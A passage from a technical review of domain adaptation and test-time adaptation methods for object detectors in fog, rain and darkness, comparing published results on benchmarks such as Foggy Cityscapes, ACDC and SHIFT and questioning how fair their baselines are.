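| MRT | Yes | 51.2 | 68.7 | 35.9 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| Oracle | – | 48.7 | 71.8 | 31.3 | 53.9 | 41.0 |

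MRT leads Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher by 5.7 points, and nearly 90% of that lead comes from trucks, buses and trains. Labelled clear images give the student true examples of these rarer classes throughout training, whereas pseudo-labels tend to omit them. MRT may have scored higher than the oracle because it trained on both clear and foggy images, while the oracle trained only on foggy ones.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the loss, because every foggy image in it has a labelled clear counterpart. Daytime images from BDD100K have no such counterparts. With those images as the target, Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher scored 39.6, compared with 33.7 for MRT and 66.2 for an oracle, so most of the loss remained with both methods.

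### Two speeds for one teacher

He and colleagues started from a trade-off in the exponential moving average. When the teacher kept 99.8 per cent of its weights at each step, it improved quickly, then absorbed the student's errors and declined. At 99.96 per cent it was stable but learned too slowly about the fog. Their method therefore gives each weight i one of two rates:

$$\theta_{T,i} \leftarrow \alpha_i\,\theta_{T,i} + (1-\alpha_i)\,\theta_{S,i}, \qquad \alpha_i = 0.997 \text{ or } 0.9996$$

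At each step, the method pools the pseudo-labels of the teacher and student models and computes how strongly each of the teacher's weights affects the teacher's error against them. The most influential tenth of these weights move 7.5 times as far towards the student's as the others do. Early in training, the most influential weights are mostly in the backbone, which handles low-level appearance, and later they are mostly in the encoder and decoder.

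A plain teacher and student, with parts of the student's images masked out, scored 39.8. Pooling the labels raised the score to 41.3, using the two rates alone raised it to 44.6, and doing both raised it to 45.5. Adding the two rates to MRT improved its score by only 0.4 points, so they seem to matter mainly when labelled images are missing.

The result also depends on settings that are hard to choose without labels. Raising the teacher's confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the score from 45.5 to 42.9. A maintenance unit with only unlabelled images could not directly tell which threshold was better.

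### Borrowing features from a general-purpose network

DSOD uses DINOv2, whose general visual features depend less on clear weather than those of a detector trained on Cityscapes. A linear layer converts them to the detector's format, and the method adds them to the detector's own features:

$$F_{fused} = F_{detector} + w\,F_{DINOv2}$$

If w is too large, the later layers receive features they were not trained to process, and accuracy fell sharply when w exceeded 0.4. The developer can choose w without labels by running the original and fused detectors on the same foggy images and finding the value at which their boxes and scores start to diverge quickly. During adaptation, w rises gradually from zero. Another loss makes the detector's features more similar to those of DINOv2, mainly around pseudo-labelled objects.

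Running DINOv2 alongside the detector adds computation to every image. A second training stage avoids this by freezing the adapted model and using it as an extra teacher for an ordinary Deformable DETR. The resulting detector is the distilled version in the table.

DSOD's published means look too high. The paper reports 48.1 for DSOD and 46.9 for the distilled version, but the eight class scores average 46.4 and 46.5. If the class scores are correct, DSOD's lead over Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher would be about one point instead of 2.6, and distillation would not lower the mean score. A plain teacher and student reached 39.6 in the same study, so more than half of the gain came from ordinary self-training.

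Source-free adaptation can process the same images many times, and a developer can test the finished model before anyone uses it. DSOD, for example, made 30 passes over the foggy images in its first stage. A detector that adapts during use doesn't have time for repeated passes, and developers can't test each updated version before it is used.

### Recomputing the mean and variance

The smallest test-time change is to batch normalisation. This layer rescales each channel, meaning one type of feature such as a vertical edge, so that later layers receive values in a familiar range:

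$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The layer stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training, and γ and β are learned weights. Suppose a channel responds to edges and has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear images. The edge of a truck gives a response of 8. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer outputs (8 − 4)/2 = 2, a strong signal.

If fog cuts every response to a quarter, the truck's edge gives 2. With the clear-day mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2, the layer outputs (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Many networks set negative values to zero at the next step, so the edge disappears. In the foggy images, the mean response is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the layer uses these values instead, it outputs (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2, the same as on a clear day. This correction needs no labels or training.

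But an empty scene can produce the same statistics as fog. A clear image of a bare field might also have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 because it contains few edges. Normalization would then make a faint track in the grass, with a response of 2, as strong as the truck. It also uses one mean and standard deviation for the whole image, although fog weakens distant objects far more than near ones. Estimates from a single image can be especially misleading, so most of these methods average over a batch of images.

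In *Continual Adaptation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of this type, NORM and DUA, on SHIFT, a computer-generated driving dataset. They ran a Faster R-CNN detector under seven conditions, apparently in the order of the rows below.

| Condition | No adaptation | NORM | DUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 49.4 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Overcast | 37.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 |
| Fog | 19.7 | 22.9 | 27.7 |
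| Rain | 43.1 | 44.7 | 31.9 |
| Dawn | 20.1 | 25.1 | 15.2 |
| Night | 35.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| Clear | 45.6 | 45.5 | 21.1 |
| Mean | 35.9 | 37.7 | 27.3 |

DUA's simple update can greatly help or harm a detector, depending on the sequence. It gained eight points in fog, then lost more than half the detector's accuracy in clear weather. NORM gained less but did almost no harm. In two other SHIFT sequences, where the weather drifted between clear and fog or rain, DUA averaged 22.5, compared with 13.8 without adaptation. Li, Wu and colleagues' own far more complex method averaged slightly less, at 22.2, although they describe it as the best.

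Adapting only the batch-normalisation layers also lowered accuracy in a test reported in *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, 2026). In thick synthetic fog, a Cityscapes detector scored 11.9 mAP50 without this adaptation and 8.7 with it. Many transformers offer even less to adjust because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance afresh for each input and stores neither.

### Making the detector more certain

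The next step up is to train a few weights during use. *Tent* (2020), a method for classifiers, adjusts γ and β in the batch-normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here p_c is the probability of class c. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 between truck and bus has an entropy of 0.67, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. The update therefore favours confident predictions. With a single image, it could push the most likely class towards certainty even if that class is wrong. *Tent* reduces this risk by applying the same adjustment to a whole batch.

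Entropy minimization makes a model more confident, which helps only if its confident predictions tend to be correct. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) argues that the method needs a well-calibrated model and a batch of images from one domain. A detector that receives single frames in changing weather may have neither. *COME* (2024) goes further and calls entropy minimization inherently problematic at test time, because low entropy on every sample is undesirable. Some images are ambiguous, and the model should remain uncertain about them.

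Detection adds three difficulties. The first is that a detector can become more confident that nothing is there, whereas a classifier must normally choose one of its classes. Suppose fog lowers a truck's score from 0.8 to 0.3. The entropy of a yes-or-no score peaks at 0.5, so the quickest way to reduce entropy is to move the score from 0.3 towards zero, which makes the detector more confident that there is no truck.

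Background candidates also outnumber objects. If a detector produces 290 background boxes that each score 0.05 and ten boxes around real objects that each score 0.3, the background accounts for about 90 per cent of the total entropy. Lowering all the scores reduces the total, even though it hides the ten objects.

The third difficulty is that class entropy doesn't measure whether the box fits, because the box's four coordinates are numbers rather than probabilities. *POEM* (2025) similarly describes the usual classification loss as unsuitable for the numerical outputs of pose estimation.

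*VLOD-TTA* (2025) illustrates the first difficulty with a photograph of a person and several birds. The detector drew 94 overlapping boxes around the person, but none scored above 0.16. Minimising entropy raised the scores of the birds and suppressed the person. The detector found the person when the paper's method gave more weight to groups of boxes that agree on a location. Such agreement is useful evidence that a detection is correct, but a detector can also draw many overlapping boxes around something it has misidentified, such as a rock.

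The method can still work despite these objections. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the best result in real snow came from BufferTTA, which trains small added layers by minimising entropy. It raised a detector's score from 11.0 to 17.2.

### FogTTA learns from one image at a time

Teacher-student learning on the live stream can change every weight. In FogTTA, Abedi and colleagues apply it to RF-DETR, a recent real-time transformer that builds on DINOv2. The deployed detector serves as the teacher, and each incoming image goes through these steps:

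1. The teacher processes two slightly altered versions of the image, and the method merges the results.
2. It keeps at most 300 boxes with scores of at least 0.3 and removes near-duplicates.
3. The student learns from these boxes on a strongly altered version of the image. Its loss gives uncertain and badly placed boxes less influence.
4. The teacher keeps 99.9 per cent of its own weights and takes 0.1 per cent from the student.

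The detector trained on clear Cityscapes images, then saw each training image of Foggy Cityscapes once, without labels. The scores below are AP50.

| Class | Source-only | FogTTA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 52.7 | 53.8 | 57.1 |
| Rider | 54.9 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Car | 71.6 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Truck | 43.1 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Bus | 66.7 | 68.3 | 76.4 |
| Train | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Motorcycle | 47.6 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
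| Bicycle | 50.3 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 56.1 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

FogTTA gained 1.5 points, closing about a third of the gap to the oracle. All eight classes improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the gain is only slightly larger than the one-point variation that Zhang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Without the confidence threshold and the special loss, the score was 56.3, barely above the score with no adaptation. Changing the rule for near-duplicates moved the score between 57.0 and 57.6.

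Abedi and colleagues scored the adapted model on the separate validation set after it had finished learning. The score shows that what the model learned carries over to new streets, but it does not measure accuracy while the model is still adapting. A vehicle needs good detections from the first minute of fog, when the model has hardly changed.

The stream was also unusually favourable because it consisted of Cityscapes images with synthetic fog added, and the detector had first trained on the original images with labels. The teacher had already learned where the objects in these scenes were, so its pseudo-labels were probably better than they would be on an unfamiliar road.

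FogTTA's lead over other methods comes mostly from its detector, RF-DETR. The three other test-time methods in the comparison used older detectors and scored 28.7 to 33.7. Even without adaptation, RF-DETR scored more than ten points higher than the best of those methods.

### How long adaptation takes

The teacher's update rate sets a time scale. If it keeps a share φ of its weights at each update, the original weights still make up φⁿ of the average after n updates. This falls to one half when

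$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \varphi}$$

For FogTTA's φ of 0.999, that is about 693 updates, or 69 seconds at ten updates a second. The table assumes the same update speed for other published rates.

| φ | Where it was used | Half-life in updates | Time at 10 updates a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher, fast weights | 231 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | FogTTA | 693 | 69 seconds |
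| 0.9996 | Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher, other weights | 1,733 | 2.9 minutes |
| 0.9999 | TTA-DAME, described below | 6,931 | 11.6 minutes |

The half-life measures only how fast the teacher follows the student. The student also needs time to learn, and neither figure shows how quickly accuracy improves. If FogTTA processed one foggy version of each of the 2,975 training images, its original weights made up about 5 per cent of the final average. Processing that many images at ten a second would take about five minutes.

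A drone flying at 15 metres a second crosses a 450-metre-wide fog bank in 30 seconds. In that time, at FogTTA's rate, the teacher would move 26 per cent of the way towards the student, and the change would remain when the drone reached clear air. Slow averaging suits weather that lasts for hours, but in short patches of fog the detector may adapt too late to help and then lose the adaptation just as slowly.

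### Removing some features and repairing others

CD-Buffer adapts parts of the network according to how badly the weather has affected them. Before deployment, the developer stores the average features of clear images. During use, the method compares the features of each batch of 16 images with these averages, channel by channel. It switches off about 5 per cent of the channels, favouring those that have changed most. Small added layers then repair the remaining signal, most strongly where the method has suppressed a channel. Training pulls the mean and spread of the features back towards their clear-weather values.

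Song and colleagues tested it with Faster R-CNN on KITTI images with synthetic fog, at visibilities of 50, 75 and 150 metres, and on ACDC images of real bad weather. The detector was trained on clear KITTI images for the KITTI tests and on Cityscapes for the ACDC tests. ActMAD updates every weight so that the detector's features match those stored from clear weather. The scores are mAP50, averaged over three runs.

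| Method | KITTI, 50 m | KITTI, 75 m | KITTI, 150 m | ACDC fog | ACDC snow | ACDC rain | ACDC night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.3 | 30.8 | 50.5 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| BufferTTA | 23.2 | 33.1 | 52.5 | 24.2 | 17.2 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| ActMAD | 39.7 | 50.0 | 60.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| CD-Buffer | 44.8 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 8.9 |

On KITTI, CD-Buffer's gains of 18 to 25 points are far larger than FogTTA's. The detector scored 85.8 on clear images and 64 points less in 50-metre fog. CD-Buffer recovered a little over a third of that loss, and about half of the loss in 150-metre fog. The table may overstate the gain at 50 metres, because CD-Buffer scored only 34.9 on its first pass through that fog in a later experiment. The table's higher score might come from several passes over the same images, which a moving vehicle would not get.

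The ACDC results look weaker. CD-Buffer raised the night score from 4.8 to 8.9, which is still too low to be of much practical use. The Cityscapes detector scored only 24.8 even on clear images. Mahin and colleagues' larger YOLO models reached about 32 on ACDC at night without adapting, though they were tested on four classes instead of eight and trained on far more images.

Methods that improve detection in thick fog can reduce accuracy in mild weather. ActMAD gained 18 points at a visibility of 50 metres but lost four at 375 metres, where the unadapted detector scored 69.6. It also lost accuracy in the two lighter of three rain tests. CD-Buffer improved accuracy in all of these conditions, reaching 75.0 at 375 metres, although another method scored slightly higher in lighter rain.

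Collecting 16 images takes 1.6 seconds at ten frames a second, so the detector either delays its output or produces it first and adapts afterwards. CD-Buffer also cut the speed on a workstation graphics card from 73 frames a second to 16. A light version, which adapts only the first of the backbone's four stages, ran at 36 frames a second.

### When the weather keeps changing

Li, Wu and colleagues designed their method for weather that changes while the detector is in use. It keeps the detector's main weights fixed and adds two sets of small matrices to its backbone. The first set is meant to capture features that stay the same in any weather, and the second is meant to capture features specific to the current conditions, which the method subtracts. A diffusion model, trained beforehand on clear images, generates new values for the matrices from the current image. To limit forgetting, the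 method pulls the features of each detected object towards the stored clear-weather average of its class.

The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime street scenes and ran it through four conditions in turn. SKIP is an earlier method for deciding when an update is worth making. The scores are average precision in per cent.

| Condition | Images | No adaptation | SKIP | Li, Wu and colleagues' method | Change from no adaptation |
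|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at dusk | 3,501 | 29.6 | 34.1 | 35.7 | +6.1 |
| Fog by day | 3,775 | 33.4 | 32.9 | 33.7 | +0.3 |
| Rain at night | 2,494 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 18.2 | +5.0 |
| Clear night | 26,158 | 35.5 | 32.6 | 35.3 | −0.2 |

The published average rises from 27.9 to 30.7, but the only real improvement is in rain. The method made almost no difference in fog or on clear nights, and SKIP lowered the score in both. Nearly three quarters of the images were taken on clear nights. If the average were weighted by number of images, the new method would gain 0.8 points instead of 2.8, and SKIP would lose 1.4. A user would need to know how often each condition occurs before deciding whether the update is worthwhile.

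Adaptation can also reduce accuracy when the weather clears. In another test, the same team tested detectors on images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, and then on undamaged images. On the undamaged images, the unadapted detector scored 44.2, the team's method 42.4, an ordinary teacher-student method 40.3, and ActMAD 34.3.

Song and colleagues tested each method on a sequence of fog repeated ten times, with visibility rising from 50 to 75 and then 150 metres before dropping back. Each method kept its changes from one stage to the next. The table shows each method's score at 150 metres, the lightest fog. WHW trains small layers alongside the backbone.

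| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ActMAD | 64.7 | 61.0 | 54.1 | 46.7 |
| WHW | 65.5 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| CD-Buffer | 69.9 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 63.5 |
| CD-Buffer, light version | 67.9 | 69.1 | 70.2 | 68.5 |

ActMAD began 14 points ahead of the unadapted detector and ended four points behind it. CD-Buffer lost seven points between the second and tenth rounds, although Song and colleagues describe its performance as consistently improving. The light version held steady, and by the tenth round it did better than the full one at all three fog levels. Changing fewer layers seems to have slowed the accumulation of errors. Some of the decline could also come from repeated training on the same scenes, which presumably returned each round.

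Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*, instead limit the changes by resetting weights at random. Their system, TTA-DAME, uses a teacher and student on driving video from SHIFT, and each of the student's weights has a 10 per cent chance of being reset to its original value. If this happens at every update, a weight keeps, on average, what it learned in only about the last ten updates. The resets raised average precision, on the stricter range of overlaps, from 47.1 to 47.8.

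TTA-DAME handles darkness by switching detectors instead of adapting one. A classifier sorts frames into day and night with 94.5 per cent accuracy, and sends night frames to a separate detector trained on artificially darkened images. This added only 0.4 points, but switching takes effect on the first dark frame, whereas TTA-DAME's teacher would need more than eleven minutes to move halfway towards its student. With more varied training images, contrast correction and a combination of three detectors as well, the full system reached 49.4, against a baseline of 47.1. That baseline already adapted to the stream, so these figures do not show how much adaptation itself contributed.

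## How large are the gains against fair baselines?

Much of the accuracy credited to domain adaptation comes from better training in general. On Foggy Cityscapes, the published gains of five methods over a source-only model ranged from 18 to 27 points. These gains shrank to about four points or less when Kay and colleagues trained the source-only model as carefully as the adapted ones and started all of them from a better pre-trained network. Adaptation adds even less to stronger detectors, and labelling a small set of target images sometimes helps more than adaptation.

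### Why the old reference points were too low

Kay and colleagues built Align and Distill (ALDI), a software framework that runs feature alignment and self-training methods under the same conditions. Adapted detectors usually train on strongly altered images, with changed colours or erased patches, and their final weights are an exponential moving average of the student's weights. Neither technique needs target images, but earlier researchers often left both out of the source-only model and the oracle. The gains they reported for adaptation therefore included the gains from these two techniques.

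Adding the two techniques to a source-only Faster R-CNN raised its AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points, from 51.9 to 59.1, without training on any foggy images. The oracle gained 2.6 points, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 12.7 to 8.1 points. Kay and colleagues conclude that the baseline should also include any technique that works without target data.

Published scores were also hard to compare. Adaptive Teacher, which combines self-training with image-level alignment, and MIC were tested against different ground-truth labels. Adaptive Teacher's published score was 3.3 points higher, but MIC scored higher when both were tested on the same labels. When Kay and colleagues rebuilt both methods in ALDI with the type of backbone they had originally used, Adaptive Teacher was again clearly ahead. The gap narrowed with a newer backbone.

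### The share of the gap closed

A gain in points means little without knowing how much there was to gain. If S is the source-only score, A the adapted score and O the oracle's, then

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A-S}{O-S}$$

ALDI++, the team's own method, scored 66.8 on Foggy Cityscapes with a ResNet-50 backbone, compared with 59.1 for the source-only model and 67.2 for the oracle. It closed 7.7 points of the 8.1-point gap between those two models, or 95 per cent. With VitDet, a stronger transformer backbone, ALDI++ scored 71.0, the source-only model 68.1 and the oracle 74.5, so ALDI++ closed 2.9 points of a 6.4-point gap, or 45 per cent.

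A negative share means adaptation made the detector worse, and a share above 100 per cent means the adapted detector beat the oracle. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. With VitDet, a one-point chance variation in the adapted score would change the share by 16 percentage points.

### Five methods run again

The table shows AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes. The first column lists scores from earlier papers, and the others list scores from the new runs. Pre-training on COCO gives a detector a better start than pre-training on ImageNet, because ImageNet is a set of photographs for classification, while COCO also has boxes around objects.

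| Model | Published | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, COCO | VitDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 23.5 | 51.9 | 59.1 | 68.1 |
| UMT (self-training and CycleGAN) | 41.7 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| SADA (alignment) | 44.0 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| PT (self-training with soft targets) | 47.1 | 51.5 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| MIC (self-training with hidden patches, and alignment) | 47.6 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 70.6 |
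| Adaptive Teacher | 50.9 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| ALDI++ | – | 63.9 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| Oracle | 42.7 | 62.4 | 67.2 | 74.5 |

In the published figures, all five earlier methods gained at least 18 points and four beat the oracle. Adaptive Teacher closed 143 per cent of the gap. With the COCO-trained ResNet-50, it closed 52 per cent, slightly more than the "less than half" that Kay and colleagues give for all earlier methods. With VitDet, it scored lower than the unadapted model. The VitDet source-only model scored higher than every ResNet-50 model in the table, including the oracle, so switching to a better backbone raised the score more than any adaptation method did.

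The comparison is unfair to SADA, which ran without strong alterations or weight averaging. A source-only model trained the same way scored 51.9 with COCO pre-training. SADA beat that model by 2.3 points, although it scored 4.9 points below the common baseline. The other methods' own source-only models scored close to the common baseline.

Results on two other datasets show how much the benefit depends on the task. When car detectors were adapted from video-game images to Cityscapes, only ALDI++ beat the COCO-trained source-only model, by 78.2 to 76.8, closing 15 per cent of the gap. With ImageNet pre-training, PT and MIC beat the source-only model too. Adaptation helped much more in sonar images of salmon from a new river site. ALDI++ raised the score from 66.7 to 76.1 and MIC raised it to 75.5, both above the oracle's 73.8, although the paper's text says that no earlier method beat a fair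 oracle. An oracle trained only on target images is not a true upper limit, because adapted models also learn from labelled source images. Here the oracle trained on about 29,000 frames from the new site, while the adapted models also had about 77,000 labelled frames from the old one.

*ALDI-ray* (2025) applied ALDI++ to security X-ray images. ALDI++ scored higher overall than the source-only model, but one class of object did not improve.

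### Where the gain comes from

Kay and colleagues tested the two main ingredients separately on Foggy Cityscapes, using the COCO-trained ResNet-50.

| Training | AP50 |
|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.1 |
| Feature alignment | 61.7 |
| Self-training | 63.7 |
| Both | 63.9 |

Adding alignment to a detector that already uses self-training gains only 0.2 points, probably because self-training already makes features from clear and foggy images more similar. In this test, self-training reduced the measured distance between them more than adversarial alignment did. Alignment also made training less stable, so ALDI++ leaves it out.

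Details that papers often omit had larger effects. Self-training reached 52.6 when the student's foggy images were only flipped and rescaled. Also changing their colours raised this to 59.0, and erasing patches as well raised it to 63.1. Using MIC's masks instead of erasing gave 64.3. The total increase of 11.7 points is larger than the 7.7 that ALDI++ gained over the fair baseline with the same backbone. Averaging the weights was just as important. A teacher that never changed scored 52.9 and one that copied the student at every step scored 53.8, while one that used a slowly moving average of the student's weights scored 63.5.

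ALDI++ first trains on strongly altered clear-weather images while averaging the model's weights, so that the teacher's labels are better from the start. It then uses soft targets, MIC's masks and equal numbers of clear and foggy images. The first stage alone improved the score by 4.7 points over starting directly from COCO weights and cut training time to a tenth. Soft targets added 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

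When the team removed the clear images from self-training, the score fell from 64.5 to 59.3, about the level of the fair source-only model. Methods designed for source-free adaptation may lose less. Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher gained 16 points, but it started from a source-only score of 29.5, and its gain over a better-trained baseline would probably be smaller.

### Help that a real user would not have

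Developers of adaptation methods need labelled target images to choose settings, even though the methods are supposed to work without them. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions with different confidence thresholds and stopping times, tests each on labelled foggy images, and publishes the best. A user with only unlabelled images could not pick the best version this way. For Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher, the choice of threshold alone made a difference of 2.6 points.

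Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects their own results as well as all earlier ones, so they treat them all as upper bounds. The rules of their sonar benchmark even let researchers choose a model using the images that determine its final score. Earlier research that they cite found that adaptation may bring no improvement when developers have to choose settings under realistic conditions.

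The target images in benchmarks also contain plenty of the objects to be detected. In *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2026), the unlabelled training images from a driving simulator showed the new conditions but none of these objects. Adaptive Teacher scored 21.5, compared with 44.7 for the source-only detector, because any pseudo-label it produced on these images was wrong. CycleGAN still gained 4.6 points and the paper's own method 10.1. An armed force could easily have many night images of empty roads and none of enemy vehicles, so this failure may matter more in practice than a few points on Foggy Cityscapes.

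### DINO Teacher and large pre-trained networks

If a student's own teacher labels foggy or dark images poorly, a larger network might do better. Lavoie and colleagues tested this with DINO Teacher. They froze the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and trained a detection head on it with labelled Cityscapes images. The resulting detector labelled all the target images once. A much smaller student then learned from those labels and the clear Cityscapes images, while another loss pulled its features towards those of a smaller DINOv2 model.

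The table shows mAP50 for daytime BDD100K and the four ACDC conditions. The student used the old VGG16 backbone for BDD100K and ResNet-50 for ACDC.

| Detector | BDD100K | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, source-only | 29.1 | 61.2 | 19.7 | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Student, labelled target images only | 54.4 | 48.6 | 24.6 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| Large labeller, source-only | 51.1 | 65.8 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
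| Student, DINO Teacher | 47.8 | 68.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 56.8 |
| Student, labelled source and target images | 51.6 | 70.3 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 57.5 |

The student gained 16.7 points at night, but the labeller still scored three points higher than the student without using any night images from ACDC. The labeller also beat the student that had true labels for 400 night images. By Kay and colleagues' rule, the labeller is a source-only baseline. On BDD100K, at night and in rain, adaptation transferred part of the labeller's accuracy to a network small enough for a vehicle. That is useful, but it is different from learning something new about the dark. In fog and snow, the student outscored the labeller by 2.8 and 7.5 points. Each ACDC test has only about 100 images, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

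The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the choice of oracle. At night, DINO Teacher closed 95 per cent of the gap to the student trained on labelled source and target images. Its gain was 341 per cent of the gap to the student trained on the 400 night images alone, which means it outperformed that student.

Better labels account for most of the improvement on BDD100K. Lavoie and colleagues' version of Adaptive Teacher scored 31.8. Replacing its pseudo-labels with the large labeller's raised the score to 46.8, while replacing its adversarial alignment with DINOv2 features raised it to 35.3. Both changes together gave 47.8.

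SLE-T, a successor to DINO Teacher, gives DINOv2 extra information about local textures and matches the resolution of its features to the student's. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, report a score of 57.6 on Foggy Cityscapes. That is 4.4 points above the 53.2 they got when they ran DINO Teacher themselves, but only 2.2 above the 55.4 that Lavoie and colleagues had published for it. The new runs used four images per training step instead of 16, which could explain part of the difference between the two DINO Teacher scores.

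Both teams kept VGG16 for this benchmark to make their results comparable with earlier papers. As a result, the adapted SLE-T scores lower than ALDI's source-only ResNet-50, which reaches 59.1. The ResNet-50 was pre-trained on COCO and used larger images, but a practitioner could do the same.

### What adaptation adds to a strong detector

Lavoie and colleagues repeated the BDD100K test with three student backbones. DINO Teacher gained 18.7 points with VGG16, 14.6 with ResNet-50 and 10.0 with a small transformer initialised with DINOv2 weights, while ordinary self-training gained 1.0, 4.8 and 3.2 points respectively. A good student can therefore still gain a lot if a much larger network provides the labels.

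Without such a network, the gains are small. ALDI++ added 2.9 points to VitDet in synthetic fog, 2.1 in the sonar test and 0.1 in the video-game test, where the oracle was 8.1 points higher. In FogTTA, RF-DETR scored 56.1 before adapting and gained 1.5 points. It seems reasonable to expect a gain of two or three points for a strong detector from 2025 or 2026 that adapts with its own labels in fog. Gains may be larger at night, but none of the fair comparisons above tests a strong detector in those conditions.

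Broad pre-training does not replace labelled road images. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, scored only 34.3 on Foggy Cityscapes without further training. Combining its knowledge with that of a detector trained on Cityscapes, and adapting to the foggy images, gave 52.9 with the same backbone. *Bayesian Test-time Adaptation for Object Recognition and Detection with Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that test-time adaptation raised the score of a smaller version of Grounding DINO only from 23.9 to 26.7.

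### Training for robustness without target images

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) argues that results from adaptation methods do not separate robustness from adaptation, because the detectors have had access to the target domain. Other research trains detectors for robustness alone, by varying the clear-day images or their features as widely as possible without using any target images.

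In *Simulating Distribution Dynamics*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gradually blur the features from the backbone's first layer and add noise to them over eight steps. Their method, LTFE, learns to adjust the layer's filters during these steps, and another loss keeps each object's features recognisable. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime street scenes and tested it on the same four conditions that Li, Wu and colleagues used for their test-time method. DIV, an earlier method, relies on more varied image alterations. The scores are mAP50.

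| Method | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 48.1 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| Li, Wu and colleagues' test-time method | – | 35.3 | 35.7 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
| DIV | 52.8 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 24.1 | 37.2 |
| LTFE | 58.4 | 43.1 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 41.2 |
| LTFE with a Swin-T backbone | 64.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 | 33.4 | 46.4 |

LTFE beat the test-time method in every condition, by 4 to 8 points. LTFE also adjusts during use, by computing new filters from each test image, but it still led by 2 to 7 points without that adjustment. DIV also beat the test-time method in every condition and came within two points of LTFE except in fog. This agrees with ALDI's finding that varied training images can produce much of the gain that researchers attribute to adaptation. Switching the backbone to Swin-T, a transformer, added another 5 to 10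 points, but the comparison did not include a plain Swin-T detector, so it is unclear how much LTFE still contributed.

Part of LTFE's gain is a general improvement, since the detector's clear-day score also rose by ten points. On clear nights, the detector kept 72 per cent of its clear-day score with plain training and 74 per cent with LTFE. In rain at night, the share rose from 26 to 42 per cent. LTFE therefore made the detector more robust to rain, but most of the gain on clear nights came from better detection in all conditions.

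### Labelling a few images instead

On ACDC, DINO Teacher can be compared directly with labelling a few hundred images. Training only on 400 labelled images of one condition worked badly, scoring 12.6 points below the source-only student in fog. Adding those 400 images to the labelled Cityscapes images worked much better. Without using any target labels for training, DINO Teacher came within two points of this combination in fog, at night and in snow, and within five in rain. Its large labeller thus gave most of the benefit of labelling 400 images.

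Labelling and adaptation can also be combined. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal found that labelling between 1 and 10 per cent of the target images improved four source-free methods by 1.7 to 18.3 points. For DDT in synthetic fog, about 150 labelled images raised the score from 53.7 to 58.7. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (2025) gives both its oracle and its adapted detector 250 or 500 labelled real images, so readers can see what adaptation adds with the same number of labels.

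The strongest case for labelling comes from a study of weed detection in farm fields. In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) used ALDI and its fair baselines to detect weeds in drone images of one crop after training on another. They labelled 640 × 640 pixel tiles cut from the images. The scores are mAP50.

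| Training and test crop | Source-only | Self-training | Alignment | 5 labelled tiles | 25 labelled tiles | All tiles labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| Soybean, cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 |

On soybean, both types of adaptation made the detector worse, while training with five labelled tiles improved it by nine points and training with 25 improved it by 22. On cotton, neither adaptation nor 25 labelled tiles helped much. Self-training improved results on seven of the nine dataset pairs the team tried, in some cases by less than a point. The team used ALDI's default settings and concedes that more tuning might help. Changes in crop and weeds also differ from bad weather, so the gains may not be the same size in fog or at night.

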